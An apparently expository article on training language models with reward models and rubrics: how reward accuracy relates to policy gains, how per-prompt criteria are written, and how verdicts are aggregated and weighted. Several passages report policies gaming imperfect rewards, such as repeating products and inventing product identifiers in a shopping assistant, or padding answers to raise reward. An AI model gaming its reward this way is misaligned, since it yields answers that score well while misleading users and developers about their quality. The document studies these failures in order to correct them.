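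One explanation is that accuracy depends only on the order of the answers, whereas training also depends on the gaps between their scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, both the reward and the true quality rise slowly, even if the ranking is perfect. In their experiments, another reward model provided the gold score, which stood in for true quality. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar scores improved a small policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 60–66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the rewards and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

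This advantage is temporary, because with longer training the gold score under an inaccurate reward model levels off sooner and may fall. Basic GRPO should also reduce the problem, since it divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores reward gaps that have all shrunk by the same factor. However, some developers omit that step for open-ended prompts.

The same experiment shows why a general benchmark can mislead. A reward model trained only on comparisons of other models' answers judged 76.2% of such comparisons correctly, but only 58.7% of comparisons between the policy's own answers. One trained only on the policy's answers judged 66.0% of those comparisons correctly. Reward models that did well only on other models' answers worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

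Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, add that some of a reward model's mistakes do no harm and others can help. If the model ranks a bad answer above a good one but still scores it below the policy's average, training generally won't make the bad answer more common. To see how a mistake can help, suppose a policy usually writes competent but bland stories and only occasionally an excellent one. Rewarding the bland stories accurately can make them even more common and delay the shift toward excellent ones, so scoring them too low may speed up that shift.

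Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models each, again using another reward model as the gold standard. Accuracy usually predicted the policies' gains better when it ignored mistakes that were probably harmless, but its correlation with those gains still stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

The reasons a generative reward model gives may be more informative than its verdicts. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When they used the models to train identical policies, the reward rose in both runs, but one policy improved while the other's average over a range of tests collapsed. The reward model used in the failed run, RRM-32B, had given unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts on one benchmark, compared with 40.0% for the other model.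 In their example of such a verdict, a reward model correctly picks the kinder reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but does so because the reply has bullet points, which a policy can learn to add without becoming any kinder.

Across the seven reward models that Lai and colleagues compared, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22–0.38 with the trained policies' results, while the share of verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned had a correlation of 0.92–0.96. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because leaving out RRM-32B and recalculating from the published scores of the other six models raises the correlation for accuracy to between 0.65 and 0.81. Accuracy ranked those six fairly well but did not predict RRM-32B's failure. Lai and colleagues also relied on a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write the reference reasons and to decide which other reasons matched them.

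Tests of the trained policy can disagree too. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports runs that trained the same policy with each of five existing reward models, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters. All five raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 24 to between 41 and 52, but four lowered its score on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model increased its reward partly by writing longer answers, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. A developer who looked only at the reward, or at a test that favours long answers, could have missed this difference.

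Malik and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train their own reward model using the recipe of the top model on a leaderboard, rather than simply downloading that model. Their reward model can then share a base model with the policy and learn from the same kinds of prompts.

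## Writing criteria for each prompt

A rubric is written down, so a developer can correct it line by line, unlike a learned reward model. The hard part is writing good criteria for thousands of prompts, because criteria that look sensible can rank worse answers above better ones.

### How many prompts should one list cover?

The simplest choice is to use one list of principles for every prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, places Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) among the early attempts to make tacit ideas of quality explicit. In that method, a model compared answers using short written principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. Fixed lists are still in use. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes how the Chinese lab Moonshot had its model Kimi K2 compare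 pairs of its own answers against set criteria, including whether an answer is succinct and fully addresses the user's intent. People can check every line of such a list, but it doesn't specify what a particular prompt requires, such as which symptoms the parent of a feverish child needs to hear about.

A developer can instead write one list of criteria for each type of task. *EvoRS* (2026) has such lists for writing and role-play, which were drafted, audited and revised over several rounds until the criteria were stable and no longer repeated each other. A role-play list can include whether a character stays consistent, a criterion that would make no sense for medical advice.

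The usual practice now is to generate a separate list of criteria for each prompt, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that generating so many lists becomes expensive. The evidence mostly supports the practice. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model to write research reports using web searches. Training with a single general rubric for all questions produced a worse model than the one it started from. On HealthBench, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written criteria for the specific question picked out the better answer more accurately than broader criteria did.

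In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping assistant at Amazon, which exposed a weakness particular to criteria written for a single prompt. They measured helpfulness on 200 test conversations and counted errors.

| Reward | Helpfulness | Repeated recommendations | Invented product identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards only | 54.8 | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Criteria per prompt | 69.7 | 13.2% | 29.5% |
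| Criteria per prompt and five fixed ones | 68.8 | 1.6% | 7.7% |

When trained with only prompt-specific criteria, the policy partly satisfied them by repeating products and making up identifiers. Adding five fixed criteria aimed at these faults removed most of the damage and lowered helpfulness by less than a point. The fixed criteria alone brought helpfulness to only about 60. A sensible default is therefore to use a separate list of criteria for the substance of each prompt, plus a short fixed list for faults that could appear in any answer.

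### Who writes the criteria?

Experts can write a criterion for something that every answer so far has left out. Having them write the criteria for most of a large training set costs too much, but they can revise a model's drafts. *RUBAS* (2026) compared rubrics for 200 examples from the safety training of AI agents. The rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter than those from three models, which suggests that people mainly tightened criteria that were too permissive or too vague.

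A model that sees only the prompt can write a list of criteria with little computation and before any answers exist, as in Weng and colleagues' system, but the criteria may be generic, invented or unrelated to what answers contain. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this rubric drift. When GPT-5.1 wrote the criteria directly, a policy trained on them scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Giving GPT-5.1 a sample answer and rules for good criteria raised the score to 63.8.

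The writer can also work from a reference answer, which is an answer the developer considers ideal. The prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model sort its criteria into four groups: essential facts whose omission invalidates the answer, important reasoning, optional extras and common pitfalls. It also includes a warning that the reference isn't exhaustive. The warning is necessary because a rubric can easily turn incidental details of one good answer into requirements. Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe a rubric for a web form that required a function with the exact name "getErrorMessage", although a good program could do without it.

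Some systems mine criteria from human-written documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite QuRL (2025), which draws on web content, and ResearchQA (2025), which draws on survey articles from 75 fields. These documents supply facts that the model writing the rubric may not know. In *DR Tulu*, criteria written after a web search trained a better policy than criteria written from the model's memory. Documents are probably the best source of criteria for a literature overview, since a search can turn up the large study that contradicts the rest. They are much less useful for the tenant's email, because nobody has published an account of what that email should contain.

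### Criteria from better and worse answers

The remaining source of criteria is a comparison of answers. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from public datasets in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. A model reads the prompt, both answers and the label, and writes criteria that explain the preference. Some criteria are hard rules stated in the prompt, and others are principles, such as sound reasoning or a consistent tone. The same model then uses the rubric to judge the pair. If its verdict contradicts the original label, the system discards the rubric.

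Liu, Xu and colleagues used the surviving rubrics to train two 8-billion-parameter models: a rubric writer that works from the prompt alone, and a judge that uses the rubric to choose between two answers. In one test, the prompt asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reward models chose the longer answer for its detail, although it broke the limit. The rubric writer listed the limit as a hard rule, and the judge chose the shorter answer.

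The two models together averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks for choosing between answers, compared with 61.7 for the best rival of similar size and 57.7 for the same base model without this training. The benefit to a policy was smaller. Training a 7-billion-parameter policy on pairs that the system had ranked raised its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 77.3 to 79.5. An existing method based on checklists reached 78.6.

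Contrasts keep the criteria close to differences that actually occur, but they miss faults that both answers share. The filter can also let raters' biases through, because it checks a rubric against the label. If raters chose an answer for its bullet points, a rubric that rewards bullet points will pass. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry over biases from the data and models.

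Zhang, Feng and colleagues write criteria by comparing a stronger model's answer with one from the policy they are about to train, so the criteria target what this policy lacks. When they wrote criteria from the stronger answer alone, the trained policy's score on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard fell from 76.5 to 71.1.

### Rules for a good criterion

A criterion should test one thing. Chen and colleagues call a criterion atomic if the judge only has to decide whether the answer meets it, not how well. Splitting criteria can go too far, so *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "maximum viable atomicity". For example, one criterion should cover the tone of the tenant's whole email.

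Criteria also shouldn't overlap, because a quality that appears in two of them counts twice. Each criterion should contain the knowledge the judge needs to apply it. The first example below comes from Zhang, Feng and colleagues, and the other two apply their rules to the case of the feverish child.

| First draft | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when it freezes" | The judge has to know the science | "Explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding" |
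| "Names a warning sign and explains how to get the child to drink" | An answer that does only one of these has no clear verdict | Two criteria: "Says that a child who is hard to wake needs urgent care" and "Suggests small, frequent sips" |
| "Is well organised, with headings and bullet points" | Any answer can pass by changing its layout | "Tells the parent what to do now before giving any background" |

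Writing the required facts into a criterion makes judges more consistent. Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured how closely four models agreed with a fifth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement averaged 0.72 when the criteria contained the required facts and 0.61 when they left the facts to the judge, though the second figure comes from only 59 verdicts. But if the rubric writer gets those facts wrong, every judge will reward the same mistake.

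It also seems better to say what an answer should do than to list faults to penalise. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained one policy with only positive criteria, which scored 66.2 on HealthBench, and another with penalties added, which scored 63.2. They attribute the difference to judges being less accurate on negative criteria.

Finally, a criterion has to distinguish between the answers that a policy actually writes. Before training, Zhang, Feng and colleagues keep only prompts on which the starting policy passes between 20% and 50% of the criteria. Without this filter, the score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts fell from 76.5 to 69.7. The exact range seems to matter less on those prompts, where ranges of 10–30% and 40–60% each lowered the score by only about a point. On the creative-writing prompts, they lowered it by 4.4 and 2.4 points respectively, though the 10–30% range also left less than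 half as many prompts to train on.

### Two large collections

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025) describes a system, Rubicon, with more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models, or both together. The collection was meant to improve style as well as content, and Huang and colleagues used it to make answers sound less like typical AI prose. They report that their 30-billion-parameter model beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 by 2.4 percentage points on open-ended tests.

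RubricHub is about ten times as large, with roughly 110,000 prompts and a rubric for each. Medicine and science each supply 27% of the prompts, and the rest are instructions, writing tasks and general conversation. Li, Zhao and colleagues built the rubrics without human writers. First, several models from different companies separately write criteria from the prompt, a sample answer and the rules mentioned above. The next step merges their lists, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. The last step compares two answers that already score highly and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. For example, a check on whether code is correct might become a check on whether it handles unusual inputs efficiently.

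They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on the medical rubrics as they stood after each step:

| Rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, prompt only | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With rules and a sample answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every step helped, but a comparison using the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* is more informative. The policy scored 47.7 on HealthBench when trained with the original rubrics and 62.1 when trained with rubrics from the RubricHub procedure. Since the questions were the same, the difference should come from the criteria.

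The headline result needs more careful interpretation. After an extra stage of imitation learning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2. But it had imitated answers by GPT-5.1, which the rubrics had helped to select, so rubrics weren't its only advantage. HealthBench answers are also graded by rubric, so the test resembles the training. Li, Zhao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning separately for each field, so the medical and writing scores come from different models. On a creative-writing test, their writing model scored 70.4 and GPT-5 scored 84.0. The released Rubicon model scored 50.4 on HealthBench and 66.8 on the same writing test, but it has a different base model and training recipe.

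RubricHub's rules specify 3 to 25 criteria per rubric, but its medical and writing rubrics average more than 30, though the limit may apply only to the lists before merging. With eight rollouts per prompt, a rubric of 30 criteria requires 240 verdicts per prompt in each training step.

### Writing the prompt and the rubric together

All of these methods fail on some prompts. Nobody can write precise criteria for "explain machine learning", for example, because too many different answers would be good. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that a vague prompt produces a vague rubric, and that developers should therefore rewrite the prompt as well.

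Simply asking a model to narrow the prompt can make things worse. One user asked "how much testosterone level are safe in mens". The narrowed version asked for the upper limit in a specific 2018 guideline, and the rubric required that figure. Four sampled answers failed all six criteria. In another case, the narrowed prompt asked for a definition from a particular glossary. The rubric required the model to admit that it had no access to the glossary, and its answers failed because it tried to help instead. When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO gets no training signal from that group.

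QUBRIC, a system by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, first has four strong models answer the original prompt and extracts key points from their answers. It picks one or two of these points and writes a realistic scenario that requires them without revealing them. It then discards the scenario if the key points no longer answer it. Finally, it writes the rubric by contrasting a strong model's answer with the policy's.

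The rewritten testosterone question described a sports doctor who sees a reading of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter. The new criteria included whether the answer ruled out natural causes and considered outside sources of the hormone. Ten of the thirteen criteria gave different results across the four sampled answers.

A 32-billion-parameter policy gave these results on Arena-Hard:

| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
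|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Rubrics for the original prompts | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Prompts reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 | 51.6 |
| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| QUBRIC | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Rubrics for the original prompts didn't help here, so the prompts themselves seem to have been an obstacle. The size of the gain is less certain. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues scored the models again with a newer judge, QUBRIC's lead over the starting policy on hard prompts was 2.6 points instead of 5.5. Its score on IFEval also fell, from 84.0 to 82.3.

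A more basic objection is that the rewritten prompt is a different task. The person who asked about safe levels probably wasn't a sports doctor, and a good reply to the original might have asked why they wanted to know. QUBRIC also requires each new prompt to have one definite core answer, which the request for a story about the lighthouse keeper doesn't have. The gain in creative writing suggests that some of what the policy learns carries over to such prompts, but QUBRIC still doesn't provide a rubric for them.

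### Correcting rubrics with expert writing

Many good examples already exist for some kinds of writing. Researchers at Meta used them to test whether judges and rubrics can identify good writing, and then to fix the rubrics. They announced the work in September 2026, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

Researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from well-written computer-science papers and asked a model to write the missing part at about the same length. Without a length limit, models wrote up to three times as much and tended to score higher because of it. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. When asked only which version was better, the judges preferred the model's text to the expert original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When the judges used rubrics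 that a model had written for each section, the model's text scored higher every time.

The cause was an instruction that looked reasonable. The rubric writer had to name the concrete claims, methods and results that the section must convey, and avoid criteria that could fit any paper. This produced a long checklist that rewarded a section for retelling the whole paper. Human authors lost marks for omitting details that they had deliberately saved for elsewhere.

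Li, Jin and colleagues corrected the instruction for writing rubrics, which changed every rubric written from it. They used 52 sections from 13 papers and held out five of the papers for validation. In each round, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 wrote a rubric for each section without seeing the original, then graded both the original and its own version. Another model, Kimi K2.6, received the scores and Muse Spark's short reasons for them, with the worst failures first. It then rewrote the instruction to raise the human text's scores relative to the model's, and was told to do so "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

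On the validation papers, the human text started 4.2 points behind the model's on a ten-point scale and was 2.76 points ahead after five rounds. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human average rose only from 3.4 to 5.0. The new instruction gives the most weight to staying within the section's purpose and rewards leaving things out. Its criteria depend mainly on the type of section and much less on the paper, so the correction brought the rubrics closer again to a list per task type.

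The reversal alone doesn't prove that the rubrics now measure quality, because the procedure searched for criteria that favour the human text. Some of those criteria are debatable, such as the ban on exact results in abstracts, where many readers want them. Muse Spark 1.1 had also chosen the 13 papers by rating their writing, so "expert" here partly means whatever that model rated highly. The human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for highly rated papers and only 0.37 for poorly rated ones, which is better evidence that the rubrics track quality. The human stories were by Nobel or Pulitzer prize winners, so their standard didn't depend on a model's ratings.

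Li, Jin and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on the corrected rubrics. GPT-5.6, which hadn't provided the training reward, graded the trained model's outputs on a scale where the human original scores 10.

| Writer | Paper sections | Story continuations | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
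| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

Li, Jin and colleagues suspect that the small gain on Wikipedia came from a weak training judge. The 27-billion-parameter model may also have lacked the necessary knowledge, since the task gave it only a title and a heading.

Each writer's paper score is its lowest result on three successive sets of rubrics, because training on one set can lower the score on another. After training on the first set, the policy scored 11.0 on that set, but its score on the second fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets only returned the second score to 10.4, its level before training. The story model changed in ways that its rubric score didn't reflect. Its average sentence length grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human text. Multiplying the reward by a simple program's measure of such features brought the average down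 to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work by writing "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", where "slop" means fluent but poor machine writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence for this claim consists of 38 judgments. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. These results are unlikely to be luck, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 16 times in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 18 flips.

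The choice of readers and comparison model is a bigger weakness than the number of judgments. The readers had designed the method and may share the tastes it rewards. They compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so the claims that it writes better than larger models and comes close to experts depend entirely on the learned rubrics.

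## Turning criteria into a single score

Grading an answer against a rubric produces a list of verdicts, but reinforcement learning needs one number per rollout. An aggregation rule converts the list into that number. The choice of rule can change which of two answers training reinforces, even when the criteria and the judge's verdicts stay the same.

### The weighted sum

The usual rule divides the weight of the criteria that an answer meets by the total weight:

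reward = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of weights

A verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The division keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so a prompt with thirty criteria doesn't produce larger rewards than a prompt with five.

Suppose a parent writes, "My baby has a fever. Answer in under 150 words." Two answers meet different parts of the rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
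|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek medical care | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks the baby's age | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends fluids | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists warning signs | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | **15** | **9/15 = 0.60** | **10/15 = 0.67** |

B scores higher than A, even though it includes no advice for the parent on when the baby needs a doctor, because three less important criteria, worth 2 points each, together outweigh the most important one. A would score higher only if the most important criterion had a weight above 6.

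Negative criteria, which describe faults, can be counted in several ways. HealthBench gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, it adds up the points for every criterion that applies, divides by the total positive points available, and raises any negative result to zero. If B also recommended aspirin, which is unsafe for babies, a −5 criterion for that would reduce its score to 5/15, or 0.33.

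The alternative is to reward the absence of the fault. "Does not recommend aspirin" would be worth +5, and the total weight would rise to 20. A would score 14/20 (0.70) and B 10/20 (0.50). These are the earlier scores multiplied by 0.75, with 0.25 added, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from either set if it divides by the standard deviation. The two methods differ when penalties take the total below zero. HealthBench's rule gives the same training reward, 0, to an empty answer and to one whose only content is bad advice.

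A harsher option is a veto. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, cancels all credit from the positive criteria when a pitfall is confirmed. B would then get no credit.

Mixing these conventions can reverse a criterion's meaning. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, one example criterion is that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility, and its weight is −1. A program that multiplied verdicts by weights would subtract a point from every answer that avoided the mistake. The paper's training runs didn't have this problem because they used positive weights for pitfalls.

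### Grading each criterion or the whole list

The weighted sum is a form of explicit aggregation, in which a judge grades each criterion separately and a formula combines the grades. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the answer and the full list of criteria, labeled by importance, and gives one grade. In doing so, the judge decides how to trade the criteria off against each other.

*Rubrics as Rewards* compared the two on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. Stronger models wrote the criteria from reference answers. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The experiment had five kinds of reward:

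| Reward | What the judge sees besides the prompt and answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | Nothing | Grade from 1 to 10 |
| Rating with a reference | A reference answer | Grade from 1 to 10 |
| Fixed criteria | One generic list for all prompts | Share of criteria met |
| Explicit aggregation | Criteria for this prompt, graded separately | Weighted share of criteria met |
| Implicit aggregation | All the criteria for this prompt | Grade from 1 to 10 |

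Implicit aggregation did best overall. In relative terms, its score was up to 31% higher than the plain rating's on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The fixed list did worse than lists written for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. That can't explain the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, where the questions have known answers.

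A second experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, helps explain the gain. Training with the plain rating gave a score of 23.9%. The score was 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer and 32.0% when it had a rubric written without a reference. A rubric based on a reference gave 35.9%, about the same as human-written criteria (34.8%). Much of the advantage over a plain rating therefore comes from giving the judge specific information about the prompt, whether as a reference answer or a rubric.

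Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Across judges of different sizes, policies trained with rubric-based rewards scored between 25.0% and 27.9%, compared with 22.0–25.4% for those trained with plain ratings. The improvement was largest with the weakest judge, a 7-billion-parameter model.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of aggregation more cleanly because it kept the text of the criteria fixed. It trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on RubricHub's medical prompts and tested it against physicians' criteria that were not used in training. Training lowered the score on these criteria from 54.1 to 26.0 with a weighted sum, but only to 36.7 with one grade for the whole list. The gap was smaller on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics, where the weighted sum led to a score of 32.1 and the single grade to 34.9.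 Requiring related criteria to hold jointly helped about as much as the single grade. The single grade recovered little in science, where the criteria required whole derivations, which may have been too much for the judge to check in a single reading.

The main drawback of implicit aggregation is that a developer can no longer see which criteria produced the reward. If an answer gets 7 out of 10, the developer can't tell from the grade whether the judge noticed that the advice about seeking care was missing. But implicit aggregation requires one judgment per answer instead of seven or eight.

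### A hybrid reward

A developer can also keep the separate verdicts and add a judgment of the whole answer, as Weng and colleagues do with rubrics, checkers and global grades.

The system builds the rubric and checkers once, from the prompt alone. A small model identifies the type of task, and GPT-5 writes the weighted criteria. Another model turns any exact constraints into short Python checkers. The system runs each checker once to make sure it works. If a checker fails, a model tries up to three times to rewrite it, and the system discards it if it still fails.

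During training, each answer gets up to three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Rubric score.** The judge marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and the score is the weighted average.
- **Global score.** The judge grades the whole answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubric, and the system divides the grade by 10.
- **Code score.** This is the share of checkers that the answer passes.

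If the prompt has checkers, the formula is

reward = (rubric + code + α × global) ÷ (2 + α)

and if it has none,

reward = (rubric + α × global) ÷ (1 + α)

The coefficient α sets the influence of the global score. When it is 1, all the available scores count equally.

In the fever example, suppose that the judge gives A a global score of 0.8 and B 0.6, and that only A stays under 150 words. With α = 1, the rewards are:

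| Answer | Rubric | Code | Global | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.40 ÷ 3 = 0.80 |
| B | 0.67 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.27 ÷ 3 = 0.42 |

B scored higher on the sum alone, but A scores clearly higher on the hybrid reward, and most of the gap comes from the word limit. The checker for that limit accounts for a third of the reward, while the advice about seeking care accounts for a third of the rubric score and so only a ninth of the total. If B had kept to the limit and A had gone slightly over it, B would have scored 0.76 and A 0.47. The formula gives the code score the same weight whether the constraint is vital or trivial.

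Without a word limit, A would still win by 0.70 to 0.63 because of its higher global score. But Weng and colleagues reduce α steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps. They expect the answers to a prompt to become more alike in overall quality, so that the global score separates them less and the specific requirements matter more. B would overtake A once α fell below one third, at about step 533. At step 800, the reward would be the weighted sum again, with the same fault. Weng and colleagues did not test other schedules, and the formula has no special rule for cases where the scores strongly disagree.

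### What each part contributes

Weng and colleagues tested combinations of the three scores on RewardBench 2, with α = 1 and two different judges.

| Scores used | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as judge | Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| Global | 80.0 | 66.3 |
| Rubric and code | 77.8 | 73.8 |
| Global and code | 80.7 | 68.3 |
| Rubric and global | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| All three | 85.1 | 78.1 |

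The stronger judge did better without the rubric than with the rubric alone, but the weaker judge did much better with it. This fits evidence from *Rubrics as Rewards* that weak judges benefit most from written criteria. Combining the rubric and global scores helped both judges more than adding checkers did.

Weng and colleagues conclude that the two scores capture different aspects of quality. That is plausible, but averaging two noisy grades can improve a ranking even if both measure the same thing. The ablation doesn't include a comparison with the average of two global grades, which would have separated these explanations. Combining the scores does make the reward less dependent on which model writes the rubric. Replacing GPT-5 with an open model lowered the result by 2.0 points when the judge used only the rubric, and by 0.6 points with the full reward.

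Checkers add little to the average because few prompts have constraints that code can test, but they matter more on the prompts that do. In another experiment, Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with 16 answers each, chosen so that the answers differed in the constraints they met, and scored every answer ten times. The top-ranked answer met all the constraints 48.0% of the time without checkers and 69.5% of the time with them. This improvement is partly built in, since the same checkers supplied both the reward and the test. The effect on stability is more informative. An answer's advantage changed sign between repeated scorings 18.6% of the time without checkers and 11.8% with them. When the sign changes, training would discourage an answer it had just encouraged, only because of noise in the judge.

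The methods ranked differently when Weng and colleagues used them for training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each reward and tested it on WritingBench and on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows exact instructions.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Global | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and global | 65.7 | 58.4 |
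| All three | 69.2 | 59.3 |

With this judge, the global score had ranked answers better than the rubric did, yet training on it improved the policy's writing much less. Adding the global score to the rubric raised the WritingBench result by only half a point. As with learned reward models, a higher benchmark score didn't guarantee better training. WritingBench also grades answers against criteria, which may favour a policy trained on criteria.

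### Do the weights matter?

Rubric writers usually set weights by judgment. *Rubrics as Rewards* used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Four optional criteria still add up to 1.2, which is more than the weight of one essential criterion.

The evidence that more careful weights help is weak. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports that the policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench without importance labels and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important criteria contributed something. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria was 25.3 with reweighted medical rubrics, about the same as the 26.0 without reweighting.

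One reason may be that a criterion's actual influence differs from its written weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. Suppose a judge marks "asks the baby's age" as met for 95% of the answers that ask and 5% of those that don't. The gain is 0.90. For "uses plain language", the figures might be 70% and 40%, a gain of 0.30. If the two criteria had equal weights, the one about age would count three times as much.

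Fan and colleagues found that a small judge, Mistral-7B, had an average gain of 0.71 for yes-or-no verdicts, with large differences between criteria. They then used the correct verdicts to rescale the judge's raw scores, which measure how much more likely it is to answer "yes" than "no", so that every criterion had the same gain. This lowered the share of prompts on which the judge ordered every answer correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. The judge often grades criteria with small gains badly, so scaling up their scores also scales up the errors.

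The method limits extreme scores instead. For each group of answers, it finds a typical low score and a typical high score and moves anything outside that range to the nearer end, so one very confident verdict can't outweigh several moderate ones. This raised the share of correct rankings to 77.2%, although a stronger judge with raw scores raised it to 84.9%. The benefit was larger in training. A Mistral-7B policy started at 43.3 on WritingBench and reached 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with scores converted to probabilities, and 52.2 with limited scores, averaged over three runs.

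Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with the weights supplied by a benchmark. Across ten combinations of judge and aggregation method, the supplied weights improved the rankings in four, worsened them in four and made no difference in two. They conclude that importance is an unreliable basis for weights, but their test can't establish this because they define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, regardless of importance, which favours equal weights. Weights learned from the correct verdicts improved nine of the ten results. These weights probably compensate for the judge's errors, which is useful but doesn't show how much a criterion ought to matter.

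Overlap between criteria also changes how much influence each has on the score. In the fever rubric, "says when to seek medical care" and "lists warning signs" together award 7 points for what is nearly one piece of advice. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists an aggregation method that accounts for correlations between criteria. Criteria can also depend on one another, and a flat sum can reward an answer for explaining a step whose precondition it failed. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of these dependencies to prevent that.

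### Weights that follow the policy

A criterion's influence also depends on the rollouts in the group, because a verdict that is the same for all of them cancels out. In experiments from *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every rollout in a group.

Several methods therefore adjust the weights during training. POW3R, as Yazdani and colleagues describe it, rescales human weights according to how much the rollouts differ on each criterion, and DIVA uses the variance of the scores. *MatrixReward* (2026) has a judge compare every pair of answers on every criterion, and derives weights from how the win rates vary. In its example of eight poems, this takes 28 comparisons per criterion, but the four resulting weights are all between 0.20 and 0.30, close to the 0.25 that equal weighting would give.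 *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains agents, gives more weight to criteria that the policy often fails.

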